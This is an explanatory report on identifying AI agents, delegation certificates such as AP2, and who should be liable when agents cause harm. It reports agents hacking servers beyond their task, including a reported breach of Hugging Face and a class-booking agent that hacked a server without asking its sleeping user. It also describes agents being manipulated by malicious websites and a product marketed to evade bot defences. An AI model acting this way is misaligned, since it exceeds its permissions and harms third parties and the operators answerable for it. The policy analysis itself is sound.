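These figures are for the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and emails from developers and didn't test how the agents behaved, so some of the 21 may disclose more than their documentation suggests. But a larger count by D3 Research had similar results. eCommerceNews reports that 95.8% of the 2,175 agents D3 Research examined gave websites no additional information to verify their identity.

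A website can use ChatGPT Agent's signature to confirm that the agent sent a request, but not to identify the customer who was using the agent. A shop that suffered damage would still need OpenAI to search its logs and find the customer's account.

### Why an identifier needs someone to demand it

Developers can lose business by identifying their agents, because websites can block agents they recognise. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, didn't identify itself. Perplexity argues that an AI assistant fetching content for a user works "just like a human assistant" and may therefore ignore the instructions websites write for automated visitors. Another company, Browser Use, advertises that its agent can get past systems designed to keep bots out.

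Websites have their own reasons not to require agent identifiers. A shop that turns away unidentified agents may lose sales to one that admits them. It may also be unable to recognise an agent that looks like a Chrome browser. If it refuses every program without an identifier, it will block ordinary software that has never had one.

HTTPS, the system that encrypts web traffic and confirms a website's address, overcame a similar problem without a central authority to enforce its use. Browsers began warning people about sites that didn't use it, which gave those sites a reason to adopt it. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI assistants could likewise check other agents' identifiers and reject risky interactions, and that large companies could avoid dealing with agents without identifiers. Services could also admit unidentified agents but limit how quickly they can act. Operators who run agents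 on their own machines would need an easy way to obtain identifiers, or these measures would push them towards the big providers.

Governments could require identifiers for the most consequential services. *IDs for AI Systems* gives large financial transactions as an example, but recommends only limited experiments for now because universal requirements would bring costs and privacy risks.

The numerical example suggests that partial adoption could be enough for some operators. Suppose investigators trace 25% of harms to the company on services that don't require identifiers and 75% on services that do. If a share *s* of the harms happens on services that require them, the overall share traced is 0.25 + 0.5*s*, which passes 0.375 once *s* is more than a quarter. The company then takes the precaution even though most services still don't require identifiers, because it doesn't know in advance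 where its agent will do damage.

A scammer, by contrast, can choose where to send an agent and will avoid services that demand identifiers. *s* could therefore stay close to zero for scammers even after most of the internet had adopted identifiers. Banks and telephone companies are good places to start requiring them, because a scammer who wants to phone victims and collect their money will find it hard to avoid both.

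## Delegation certificates that prove who authorised an agent

An agent identifier may lead a shop to the person behind an agent, but it doesn't show that this person gave the agent permission to buy anything. A *delegation certificate* can show that. It is a signed statement in which a named person or company authorises an agent to do certain things. It sets limits and an end date, and includes a way to withdraw the permission early.

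A digital signature uses two linked keys, a private key that its owner keeps secret and a public key that anyone can have. The owner signs a message with the private key, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature was made with that private key and that nobody has changed the message since.

### One delegation, step by step

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design that extends two widely used systems. OAuth 2.0 lets a person give one service limited access to their account at another. For example, a traveller can let an online calendar read their itinerary from an airline. OpenID Connect adds proof of who the person is, and websites use it to let people log in with a Google or Facebook account.

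Suppose an office manager wants an agent to buy office supplies. It may spend up to $100 on each purchase, from 9 a.m. on Monday until 9 a.m. on Tuesday. Under the design by South and colleagues, she would set this up in three steps:

1. She logs in to an identity provider, such as Google. The provider issues a *user ID token*, a small signed file with information about her, just as it does when she logs in to a website.
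2. She registers the agent with the provider, and the agent receives an *agent-ID token*. This contains the agent's identifier and can also list its capabilities and limitations. An AI company could do this step in the background whenever a customer creates an agent.
3. She signs a *delegation token*. It contains a hash of each of the other two tokens (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file), so the permission applies only to this person and this agent. It also sets out what the agent may do, when the permission ends and where a shop can check whether she has withdrawn it.

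The agent can then show the tokens to any shop that trusts the identity provider.

The list of limitations in the agent's token can matter as much as the spending limit. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials. The agent can read only text, but the portal treats it like a doctor and gives it a file that includes a specialist's video assessment. The agent diagnoses the patient without the video, and the doctor overlooks its standard warning that it didn't use all the information. If the token had stated that the agent could read only text, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

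### Turning an instruction into limits

A shop's software can easily compare a price with $100, but deciding whether a coffee machine counts as office supplies is harder. South and colleagues suggest that the user write the instruction in ordinary language, have a language model translate it into exact rules, and review the rules before they take effect.

They want those rules to focus on which folders, databases and websites the agent can use, rather than on which tasks it may perform. Ordinary access-control software can enforce a list of folders even if someone has tricked the agent into trying to open others. The weak point is the user's review of the rules, because a user may miss a mistake in a long list, and people who face too many requests for approval start to grant them without reading them.

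Limits like these can be a cheap precaution. Suppose the company in the running example could spend $10,000 to issue a certificate that lets its agent read clients' records but not delete them, and to have the database enforce it. If this cut the chance of $1,000,000 in damage from 10% to 5%, the company's expected liability would fall by $50,000 × *q*, where *q* is the share of harms traced to it. The certificate is worth buying if *q* is above 0.2, while the human checks are worth buying only if *q* is above 0.375. A company that expects to answer for a quarter of the harm it causes would therefore buy the certificate but not the human checks.

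### What the shop checks and what it keeps

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 as a common set of rules for purchases by agents. Its version of a delegation certificate is a signed *mandate*. AP2's *Agent Authorization* specifies the checks in more detail than South and colleagues do. Taking the two designs together, a shop should check that:

- the signatures are genuine and come from a person or provider that it trusts;
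- the hashes match, so that nobody has combined one person's permission with another person's agent;
- the agent holds the private key that goes with the public key in the certificate, which it shows by signing the order;
- the certificate has not expired and nobody has revoked it;
- the order fits every limit in the certificate.

Under AP2, a shop's software must treat any limit it doesn't recognise as failed. The checks must also run in ordinary, predictable code, even if the shop uses a language model to talk to customers. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* explains that the agent itself is a potential attacker.

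The shop then returns a signed receipt containing its decision, a hash of the mandate and, if it refused the order, an error code. The shop and the agent can both keep copies. Payment companies can keep a separate mandate and receipt for the payment. If there is a dispute, an investigator recalculates the hashes to check that the order, the mandate and the receipt belong together. AP2 doesn't set how long anyone must keep these records or how an investigator would obtain them.

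Stored certificates could shorten the search for an operator. In the earlier phone scam, the police needed five records, each 80% reliable, so they succeeded 33% of the time. If the telephone company had accepted calls only from agents carrying their principal's certificate, and had stored each certificate, the police would have needed only the victim's call log, the stored certificate and the identity provider's record. With three records, they would have succeeded 51% of the time, which is often enough that the company in the running example would pay for human checks.

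### An allowed order, a refused order and a revocation

Suppose the office manager's agent uses a shop that downloads a new list of revoked certificates every 15 minutes.

| Monday | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | The agent orders $60 of paper | The shop accepts the order |
| 14:00 | The agent orders a $140 printer | The shop refuses because the price is over $100 |
| 15:00 | The manager revokes the certificate | The identity provider adds it to the list |
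| 15:07 | The agent orders $80 of ink | The shop accepts because its list dates from 14:55 |
| 15:10 | The shop downloads a new list | The list now includes the certificate |
| 15:12 | The agent orders another $80 of ink | The shop refuses |

The manager could still have bought the printer. Under AP2, when a shop can't confirm that an order fits the limits, the agent can ask the user to approve that exact order.

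Revocation takes up to 15 minutes to reach this shop, and 7.5 minutes on average if the manager is equally likely to revoke at any moment. Without revocation, the agent could have kept shopping for another 18 hours. Revoking the certificate doesn't cancel the 15:07 order, so the manager would have to return the ink.

The shop could remove most of the delay by asking the identity provider about every order. But it would then be unable to sell to agents whenever the provider was offline, and the provider would learn where each agent shops. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, a white paper by executives of the identity company ChainIT, suggest a compromise. A shop or payment system may rely on a saved list only if

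age of the list ≤ the smaller of the limit for this level of risk and the limit in the organisation's policy.

The list can be relatively old for a small payment to a known supplier, but the system has to check live for a new payee, a large sum or an irreversible payment. *Agent Identity Protocol*, a draft submitted to the IETF, which sets many internet standards, also requires live checks for sensitive operations.

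AP2's main specification has no procedure for revoking a mandate. It recommends making each one expire as soon as the task allows, and one of its examples lasts an hour. Early expiry limits the damage from a bad mandate without requiring a revocation list. But the office manager would have to keep approving new mandates throughout the day or accept one that could remain usable until the next morning.

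### Why a limit on each purchase is not a budget

The office manager's certificate also does not limit the number of purchases, only the price of each one, so the agent could buy 500 items at $100 each and spend $50,000.

AP2 lets a user set a total budget and a maximum number of purchases. But a shop can't tell how much the agent has already spent elsewhere. AP2's *Payment Mandate* notes that checking a budget requires tracking earlier uses of the mandate. The company that provides the payment credential can do this more easily, because the agent has to go to it before each purchase.

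Even with an accurate running total, an agent can overspend if two orders arrive together. In an example from Blackburn and colleagues, a purchasing agent has $5,000 left in its monthly allowance and proposes two payments of $4,000 at once. Each would fit the allowance on its own. Their system sets the money aside before it authorises a payment, so one proposal gets the $4,000 and the other fails. AP2 relies more on the agent's own software, which must not sign a second order under the same mandate until it has a receipt showing that the shop or payment company refused the first. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* also lets payment companies reject overlapping orders, but doesn't require them to.

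### How the designs differ

The designs differ mainly in whose word a shop has to take.

**Extensions of OAuth and OpenID Connect** rely on an identity provider. Shops and software companies already know how to work with one, so this design is the easiest to adopt. South and colleagues acknowledge that it reduces privacy, since a provider that handles every login can track an agent from one service to the next. Cruz (2026), in *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0*, similarly adds fields to existing OAuth tokens for the agent's task, its limits and the human oversight it needs.

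Under **AP2**, a user who is present for a purchase approves the exact order. If she is away, she signs the limits in advance, and the agent later signs an order that has to fit them. She approves on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls. A shop can trust her signature because an outside issuer, such as a bank, has given her a credential, or it can trust the company that provides the agent, which signs the mandate with its own key after she approves. The second arrangement is simpler, but every shop has to decide which agent companies to trust.

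According to Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol adds a signed statement of the agent's identity to each web request, while AP2 shows what the user approved but doesn't establish who the agent is. A shop that wanted to know both could use the two protocols together.

**Decentralised identifiers** work without a central identity provider. A person or agent creates an identifier from its own public key and proves control of it by signing with the private key. Other parties can issue credentials to that identifier, and the holder shows a shop only the parts the shop needs. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* argues that this suits agents because people can quickly copy and retire them across platforms that share no registrar. But anyone can create such a key, so a shop can trace it to a person only if someone the shop trusts has checked that person and issued a credential.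 South and colleagues add that developers would have to rebuild features such as revocation, for which OpenID Connect already has well-tested software.

**Provable Authority** separates the original grant of authority from the permission to make each payment. A permanent record shows who gave the agent its authority and with what limits. When the agent proposes a payment, the system checks that the authority is still current, then issues a credential that works once, for that exact payment, and expires within seconds or minutes. If someone changes the supplier's bank account after an approval, the hash of the payment changes and the approval no longer applies. This gives shops and banks stronger assurance than a long-lived certificate that the agent can reuse. But they depend on ChainIT's keys and status services, and the paper lists a compromise of ChainIT's systems among the remaining risks.

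### Which of them people use

Ordinary OAuth and OpenID Connect are used across the internet, and OpenAI has supported a limited form of OAuth for actions that customized versions of ChatGPT take on other services. The agent-specific tokens that South et al. and Cruz want to add are still proposals.

AP2 is further along than most of the others, but probably not by much. Google has published working code samples and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards for passwordless login. Software companies have begun to sell tools for it. Dock's *Truvera Enables AP2 Mandate Issuance* describes one that creates and signs mandates. But Lumar, a website-analysis company that runs a tracker, rated AP2's adoption as "early pilots" in July 2026 and found no verified third-party deployment in production. Visa launched the Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025,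 though the launch doesn't show how many shops check the signatures.

The designs based on decentralised identifiers are mostly still proposals. The IETF's *Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)* (2026), a September draft, sets out a certificate with separate blocks for what the agent may do, its limits and how long the permission lasts. The IETF's *AAP* (2026), an unrelated July draft with the same abbreviation as Cruz's, acknowledges that no reference implementation issues its identity tokens yet. Anyone can submit such drafts, and the IETF doesn't endorse them by publishing them. *Provable Authority* illustrates its protocol with an invented company and reports no results from real payments.

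### What a valid certificate leaves open

If a shop makes every check, it knows that someone with the office manager's private key authorised whoever holds the agent's key to make this kind of purchase, and that the permission was still valid when it last checked. Under AP2's simpler arrangement it knows slightly less, because the agent company signed, and the shop has to trust that company's claim that the manager approved.

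**The manager may not have wanted this purchase.** An order for $95 of the wrong ink is within her limits, and so is an order that a malicious website manipulated the agent into placing. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Secure Use of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* lists "agent coercion" among the protocol's weaknesses. She may not have read the limits either, especially since under AP2 the agent drafts them for her to sign. Better cryptography doesn't solve this problem. Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol wouldn't protect a properly authorised person whom a fraudster had deceived about an invoice.

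**The software behind the key may not be the agent she chose.** A thief could have stolen the key, or the agent's owner could have replaced the model and kept the key. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* proposes detecting such replacements by comparing an agent's behaviour with that of the model its owner registered. Blackburn and colleagues would have the agent's computing environment prove that it is running approved software, but warn that malicious code already inside that environment could still use the key.

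**The person or company named may not be able to pay.** A card issuer's approval means the shop can expect to be paid for the ink, but it doesn't show that anyone could pay for other damage the agent might do. In the running example, a certificate could correctly name the company whose agent deleted a client's records, but that would be of little use if the client had lost $1,000,000 and the company had $50,000. To address this, *Who is the 'I' in AI?* would require collateral before the agent acts.

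A valid certificate doesn't settle who is legally responsible. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, AP2 is meant to give payment networks evidence, and the networks set the rules on liability. Blackburn and colleagues don't guarantee that a court would admit their records as evidence.

Certificates could nevertheless change the outcome of some contract disputes. Under the doctrine of *apparent authority*, a deal can bind a principal who never authorised it if the other side reasonably believed that the agent had permission. South and colleagues expect certificates to reduce reliance on this doctrine, because a shop can check the permission instead of judging by appearances. A shop that sold the agent a $140 printer despite a readable $100 limit would struggle to argue that its belief was reasonable. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, the model law on electronic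 contracts, the manager might also be able to undo the purchase if she and the shop had agreed on a security procedure and the shop skipped a check that would have caught the error.

These rules protect people who deal with an agent and can read its certificate. A client whose records the agent deletes may never have seen the certificate, so for that client, a limit the agent exceeded is mainly evidence of how careful the operator was. That evidence could help an operator that had the database enforce the limit, and hurt one that wrote "do not delete records" in the certificate but gave the agent a password that let it delete them.

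## The case for making the developer pay as well

An operator can restrict an AI agent's access and check its work, but it usually can't retrain the model. If a model tends to break into computers when a task gets hard, only its developer is in a good position to remove that tendency. This is one reason supporters of developer liability want developers to share the penalty. Another is that a developer usually has more money than its customers.

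### One fix for every copy

Suppose the company in the running example is one of 1,000 similar customers of the same developer. By spending $5 million a year on better training and testing, the developer could cut each customer's chance of causing $1 million of damage from 10% to 4%. For each customer, that would cost $5,000 and prevent $60,000 of expected harm. No customer would pay for the work alone, because it would be spending $5 million to save itself an expected $60,000.

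The developer is also likely to learn of a danger first. An operator sees only its own agents, while the developer runs its own tests and receives reports from many customers. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer interviewed for *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), argues that only the first company whose agents hacked someone could say it didn't know this might happen.

Operators' own checks may become less useful as agents get faster. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that studies AI companies' models, told a Senate hearing that agents often work too fast and do too much for people to supervise them in detail (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). If he is right, the employee in the running example would catch fewer mistakes than the example assumes, and the developer would have to prevent more of them.

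### Weil's argument for strict liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil makes a detailed case for developer liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Developers profit from advanced AI, but other people bear much of the risk, so developers have too little reason to reduce it.

Negligence law doesn't fully solve this, because if nobody knows how to make a model reliably safe, a developer could follow the best existing practice, release a dangerous model anyway and owe nothing. Weil proposes that courts treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, a legal category that includes blasting with explosives. People who carry out such activities are strictly liable for the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous, even if they took reasonable care.

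Some disasters would be too large for any company to pay for and might leave no court to hear the case. Weil therefore wants courts to award extra damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, which is an expected loss of $100 million. If it also has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident with the same underlying cause, a court could charge the developer an additional $1 billion after such an accident. The extra damages would then average $100 million, equal to the expected loss from the disaster.

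This would be hard to do under current US law. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said they should rarely reach ten times the compensation. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, but Weil's argument for holding developers strictly liable for ordinary harms doesn't depend on one.

### Whether an agent is a product

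Product liability is an older way to reach a similar result. A manufacturer can owe compensation for a defective product even to someone who never bought it. If the complaint is about the product's design, US courts often ask the victim to show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer. In the running example, the alternative could be the agent with $5 million of extra training, provided the victim could find out that such an agent was possible.

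US courts haven't settled whether AI counts as a product. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, notes that a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go forward in 2025. In October 2026, OpenAI asked a Florida court to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting, arguing that ChatGPT isn't a product and that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, 2026). The argument about criminal use would be much weaker if an agent broke into a server itself.

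Congress could settle the question by passing the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products, according to Senator Hawley's office in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 makes developers liable for harm caused by defective AI. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A victim must show a defect, damage and a link between them, but doesn't have to show that the developer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. A business that substantially modifies a product takes on the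 manufacturer's liability.

The directive leaves large gaps, though. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or lost data, excluding property and data they use professionally. A corporate client whose business records the agent deleted would get nothing under it. Developers can also generally escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time.

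A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove fault in claims against developers and operators. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The EU therefore has common rules on defective AI products, but an operator's liability for careless use still depends mostly on national law.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, doesn't clearly cover a company whose agents hack someone without being told to. Prosecutors have to show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he wouldn't use the current law to bring charges in these cases.

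On 1 October 2026, Senator Hawley, a Republican, and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act to close this gap. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, describes separate tests for operators and developers:

| | Operator | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Mental state | Knowingly runs the agent | Knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack |
| What else the case requires | The agent "recklessly causes" hacking damage or loss | The developer failed to implement reasonable safeguards against hacking |
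| Consequence | Liability under the existing hacking law | Criminal and civil liability |

The operator's test is hard to interpret because software has no state of mind and so can't be reckless in the usual legal sense. Hawley's own summary is clearer because it makes the operator's conduct the issue. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes an article in which he would make users liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way".

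"Reason to know" is easy to prove against developers. After the hacks of 2026, a large developer would struggle to argue that it had no reason to expect another, so most disputes would probably concern whether its safeguards were reasonable. That standard is close to negligence, which is common in civil cases but severe in criminal ones. Murphy says the heads of AI companies could face prison. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that speakers at a congressional panel on 13 October warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law.

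The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop an operator or developer from committing, attempting or conspiring to commit a hacking offence. Victims might be able to sue too, because the existing hacking law allows a private claim by anyone who loses at least $5,000, and the bill would make developers civilly liable.

The bill covers only hacking. If the company in the running example gives its agent permission to edit a client's records and the agent deletes them by mistake, the bill probably wouldn't apply.

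As of 9 November, Dickinson Wright still described the bill as a proposal. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), an opinion piece opposing the bill, called any such proposal unlikely to pass in the current Congress.

### The hearing of 30 September

Hawley had argued for the bill the day before, at a Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue agents. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), he said a company that makes a product recklessly should be responsible for the harm, such as an agent shutting down a hospital's emergency room. He also said that anyone who makes a faulty product should pay when it hurts people. That second principle goes further than his bill because it would also make a careful manufacturer pay for harm from a faulty product.

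Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, asked Congress to make AI developers strictly liable. He thought that prosecutors would sometimes struggle to prove intent under laws written for human offenders, but that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices could already support civil cases. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wanted evaluators inside AI companies and a duty to preserve agents' written reasoning. Those records could also help a court decide whether the developer or the operator was at fault.

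Most other Republicans on the subcommittee were more worried about falling behind China, while Democrats focused on mandatory safety standards. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

### Two suits against OpenAI

The day before the hearing, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco over its agents' break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. LASST alleges that OpenAI violated California's computer crime law and Unfair Competition Law. It wants a court order that would keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems and require the company to change how it develops AI.

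LASST also relies on AB 316, California's ban on the defence that an AI acted autonomously. But the group still has to prove its claim under the computer crime law, which applies to someone who acts "knowingly and without permission". LASST alleges that OpenAI disabled safeguards against harmful hacking during its tests and then supervised the agents poorly, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. It isn't obvious that this conduct amounts to knowing access to Hugging Face in particular.

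LASST is suing OpenAI over its agents' hack of Hugging Face, which isn't part of the suit. To show it has a right to sue, LASST says it had to divert staff and money to educating regulators and the public about the incident. An OpenAI spokesperson called the suit "completely without merit" in a statement to ABC News that The Pulse of NH carried in *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. OpenAI also points out that it published a technical report, slowed development and held back a model that didn't meet its safety standards. It was still fighting the suit in early November.

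Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST's complaint calls OpenAI "both the developer and deployer" of the agents. Even a win for LASST would therefore do little to clarify how to divide liability when the developer and deployer are separate companies.

In a broader case brought by Attorney General James Uthmeier, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, alleging that they knowingly released an unsafe product that facilitates self-harm and violence. OpenAI and Altman had the case moved to federal court, but a judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

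Uthmeier then cited the agents' hacks in a request for a temporary injunction. According to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*, he wants the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved, from advertising ChatGPT as safe, and from offering it to children in Florida. OpenAI has said it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, published in late October, describes the request but does not mention a ruling.

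The suit mainly relies on consumer protection law, so it focuses on what OpenAI told the public and how it released its product. This avoids having to prove that OpenAI intended a particular hack. But the suit does less for the companies that OpenAI's agents hacked, because the injunction is meant to protect people in Florida.

### Contracts that send the bill back

Developers can try to shift their liability to customers by contract. One large provider's updated commercial terms make a business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright, which doesn't name the provider.

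If an agent leaks a stranger's data, the developer's contract with its customer doesn't stop the stranger from suing the developer, because the stranger never agreed to it. But the contract can require the customer to reimburse the developer for whatever it pays the stranger. If that clause is enforceable and the customer has enough money, the developer ends up paying nothing.

This isn't always a problem. In the running example, the company with human checks has a total cost of $50,000 a year when it bears all the liability. Adding the developer's fix would cut the company's own cost to $38,000, so it should be willing to pay up to $12,000 more for the safer agent. The fix costs $5,000 per customer, so the developer could profit from selling it.

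That works only if customers can tell which agent is safer. An operator that can't test a model properly has little reason to believe a developer's claim that its agent causes 60% less harm, and won't pay much extra for it. A customer with too little money to cover a large loss will also undervalue a safer agent.

Some legislators would restrict these contracts. Under a discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026, terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit liability would be unenforceable, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). The EU's directive likewise prevents manufacturers from excluding their liability to victims by contract.

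### Who would pay for the hacked class booking

The case of the agent that hacked a server to book its user a class comes from a discussion paper that a Singapore government working group published in May 2026. The Business Times uses it to show how hard it is to find the cause of the harm. The fault could lie in the user's instruction, the operator's safety rules or the model's training, and the people whose data leaked can't see the logs or code that might show which.

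Suppose a business runs the assistant and sells the service to the woman, using another firm's model and a third firm's software tools. Each party controlled something different:

| Party | What it controlled | What could count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | How the agent reacts to an obstacle | It knew the model sometimes hacked its way past obstacles, or never tested for this |
| Tool maker | What the agent's tools can do | The tool let the agent attack a server that it had no permission to enter |
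| Operator | The agent's access and when it must ask for approval | It let the agent take risky actions while the user slept |
| User | The instruction | She told it to get a place by any means |

In the example, the user only asked for a class, so there is little reason to make her pay. The agent recorded that it decided not to ask her because she was asleep, which helps divide responsibility between the operator and the model maker. If the operator had told the agent never to wake her, that would count against the operator, but the model maker would look more responsible if the agent had ignored an instruction from the operator to always ask.

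Under *joint and several liability*, victims do not have to work out each defendant's exact share. They have to show that each defendant is legally responsible for the harm, but can then collect the full amount from any of them. A defendant that pays more than its share can demand *contribution* from the others.

Suppose the victims lost $100,000, and a court puts 60% of the responsibility on the model maker, 30% on the operator and 10% on the tool maker. The victims could collect the whole $100,000 from the model maker, which could then claim $30,000 from the operator and $10,000 from the tool maker. If the operator were bankrupt, the other two would have to cover its $30,000. If each company owed only its own share, the victims would lose the $30,000 instead.

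Joint liability leaves the companies that hold the logs to argue over how much each of them owes. It can also be unfair, because a tool maker with 10% of the responsibility might have to pay everyone else's share. Many US states have limited joint liability for that reason. Blackburn's draft would apply it where both the developer and the operator contributed to the harm.

### Keeping the operator careful

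If the developer pays for all the damage, the operator has less reason to prevent it. In the running example, the company's human checks cost $30,000 and prevent 80% of the harm. After the developer's fix, they would cut the remaining chance of damage from 4% to 0.8%, which prevents $32,000 of expected harm. Because this is more than the checks cost, the total cost is lowest when both parties take their precautions.

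Suppose investigators trace all harm, everyone can pay, and contracts don't shift the cost:

| Who pays for the damage | Does the operator buy the checks? | Does the developer make the fix? | Precautions plus remaining harm, per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Yes | No | $50,000 |
| Developer | No | Yes | $45,000 |
| Half each, whatever they did | No | Yes | $45,000 |
| Operator if it skipped the checks, otherwise developer | Yes | Yes | $43,000 |

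A fixed split fails because the operator would pay for all of its checks but get only half the benefit, which is $16,000. The last rule works because each party pays for the harm its own decision causes.

Contribution can come close to the last rule if courts base each party's share on fault. In this example, an operator that ran the checks should owe nothing, and one that skipped them should owe more than 75% of the damage. At exactly 75%, it would expect to pay $30,000 of the remaining $40,000 in harm, the same as the checks cost. At 50%, it would expect to pay only $20,000, so it would save money by skipping the checks.

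The Business Times column raises a different objection, that developers would stop testing if they had to pay regardless of fault. This is mostly wrong about strict liability, because a developer that tests its agents well has fewer accidents to pay for. It would be true if every developer paid a flat charge, however many accidents its agents caused.

### Misuse and small developers

Developers object that they can't see what every customer does. RedState compares the Hawley and Murphy bill to making a carmaker pay when robbers escape in its car. The comparison is fair if an operator orders an agent to hack a bank, and a court could then put most or all of the responsibility on that operator. It doesn't fit an agent that hacks a server when its operator only asked it to book a class. That is more like a brake failure, for which a carmaker can be liable without knowing where the driver was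 going.

The cost to small developers is a stronger objection. A developer with only 20 customers would spend $250,000 per customer on the $5 million fix, so the fix wouldn't be worth making. If the operators all used human checks, the small developer would expect to pay $20,000 in damages per customer each year, while the large developer would spend $13,000 per customer, including the fix. The small developer would have to charge more, accept a lower profit or leave the market.

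Part of that disadvantage is justified, since the small developer's agents cause more harm. But if it leaves the market, customers could have fewer choices and competition could weaken. Developers that give their models away might leave too, because they have no sales revenue to pay damages with. The EU's directive makes a limited allowance for small software suppliers. A manufacturer that uses such a supplier's software can agree with the supplier not to seek reimbursement from it, but victims can still claim from either of them.

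Insurance could turn a rare large payment into a regular cost that a small developer can plan for. The panel that Keith covered discussed a system like the one for US nuclear power under the Price-Anderson Act, which combines compulsory insurance with a shared industry fund. But AI changes quickly, so insurers have little past data for setting prices. Different companies' systems may also share a flaw, which could lead to claims against many of an insurer's customers at once.

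## The case for penalising the agent itself

Making operators and developers pay prevents harm only if one of them could have prevented it. Arbel and colleagues expect AI agents to cause a lot of harm that no human could realistically have stopped. They therefore want the law to be able to penalise the agent as well.

They distinguish two kinds of identity. *Thin identity* means knowing which human or company is behind an AI's action, which agent identifiers and customer checks are meant to establish. *Thick identity* means knowing which lasting, goal-directed AI actor took the action, so that the law can reward or penalise that actor.

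### The Wal-Mart employee

Suppose a Wal-Mart employee goes on a killing spree, and the law can hold only Wal-Mart liable. That would make sense if a manager had ordered the killings, or if the company could easily have spotted the danger and removed the employee. But Wal-Mart usually can't know what an employee is secretly planning, and it can't watch everyone all day. The employee knows the plan and can prevent the killings simply by not committing them. The law therefore needs to be able to punish the employee too.

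Arbel and colleagues think AI agents are in a similar position. An agent's goals come from its training data, the rewards used in training, its provider's instructions, the user's request and whatever it encounters while working. Nobody controls all of these. An operator could review every decision, but would then gain little from using an agent.

In the running example, human checks cut the company's expected harm from $100,000 a year to $20,000. Suppose reviewing every action would remove the rest but cost another $200,000. The company would sensibly pay for the damage instead. If the agent could avoid the same damage for almost nothing by asking a client before it deletes a file, a penalty that influenced the agent's choices could save most of that $20,000.

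An obvious weakness of the comparison is that software, unlike the employee, doesn't fear prison. Arbel and colleagues reply that fear isn't necessary. An agent pursuing a goal already works around obstacles and drawbacks, so it should also take account of a penalty if it knows about the penalty and the penalty would make its goal harder to reach. They offer an online simulation in which language models adjust to changing legal incentives, but this falls short of showing that an agent at work would give up a shortcut to avoid a lawsuit.

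### The twins

Even an agent that responds to penalties won't be deterred if the penalty is applied to something else. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whenever either of them misbehaves.

If Betty doesn't care what happens to her twin Anna, punishing Anna does nothing to deter Betty. But if each twin is happy as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to whatever Betty does, and may give Betty all her own money before a court can take it. The law has to treat the twins as two people in the first case and as a single unit in the second. A penalty must reach everyone who shares the wrongdoer's goals, because anyone it misses can keep pursuing them.

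Copies of an AI model may or may not share a goal. If every copy wants users to get help and doesn't mind which copy provides it, deleting one does little to set back the others' goal. If each copy wants to be the one that helps, they are rivals. The model's name doesn't show which case applies, because two copies can be given conflicting tasks, and an instance identifier doesn't show what the instance wants.

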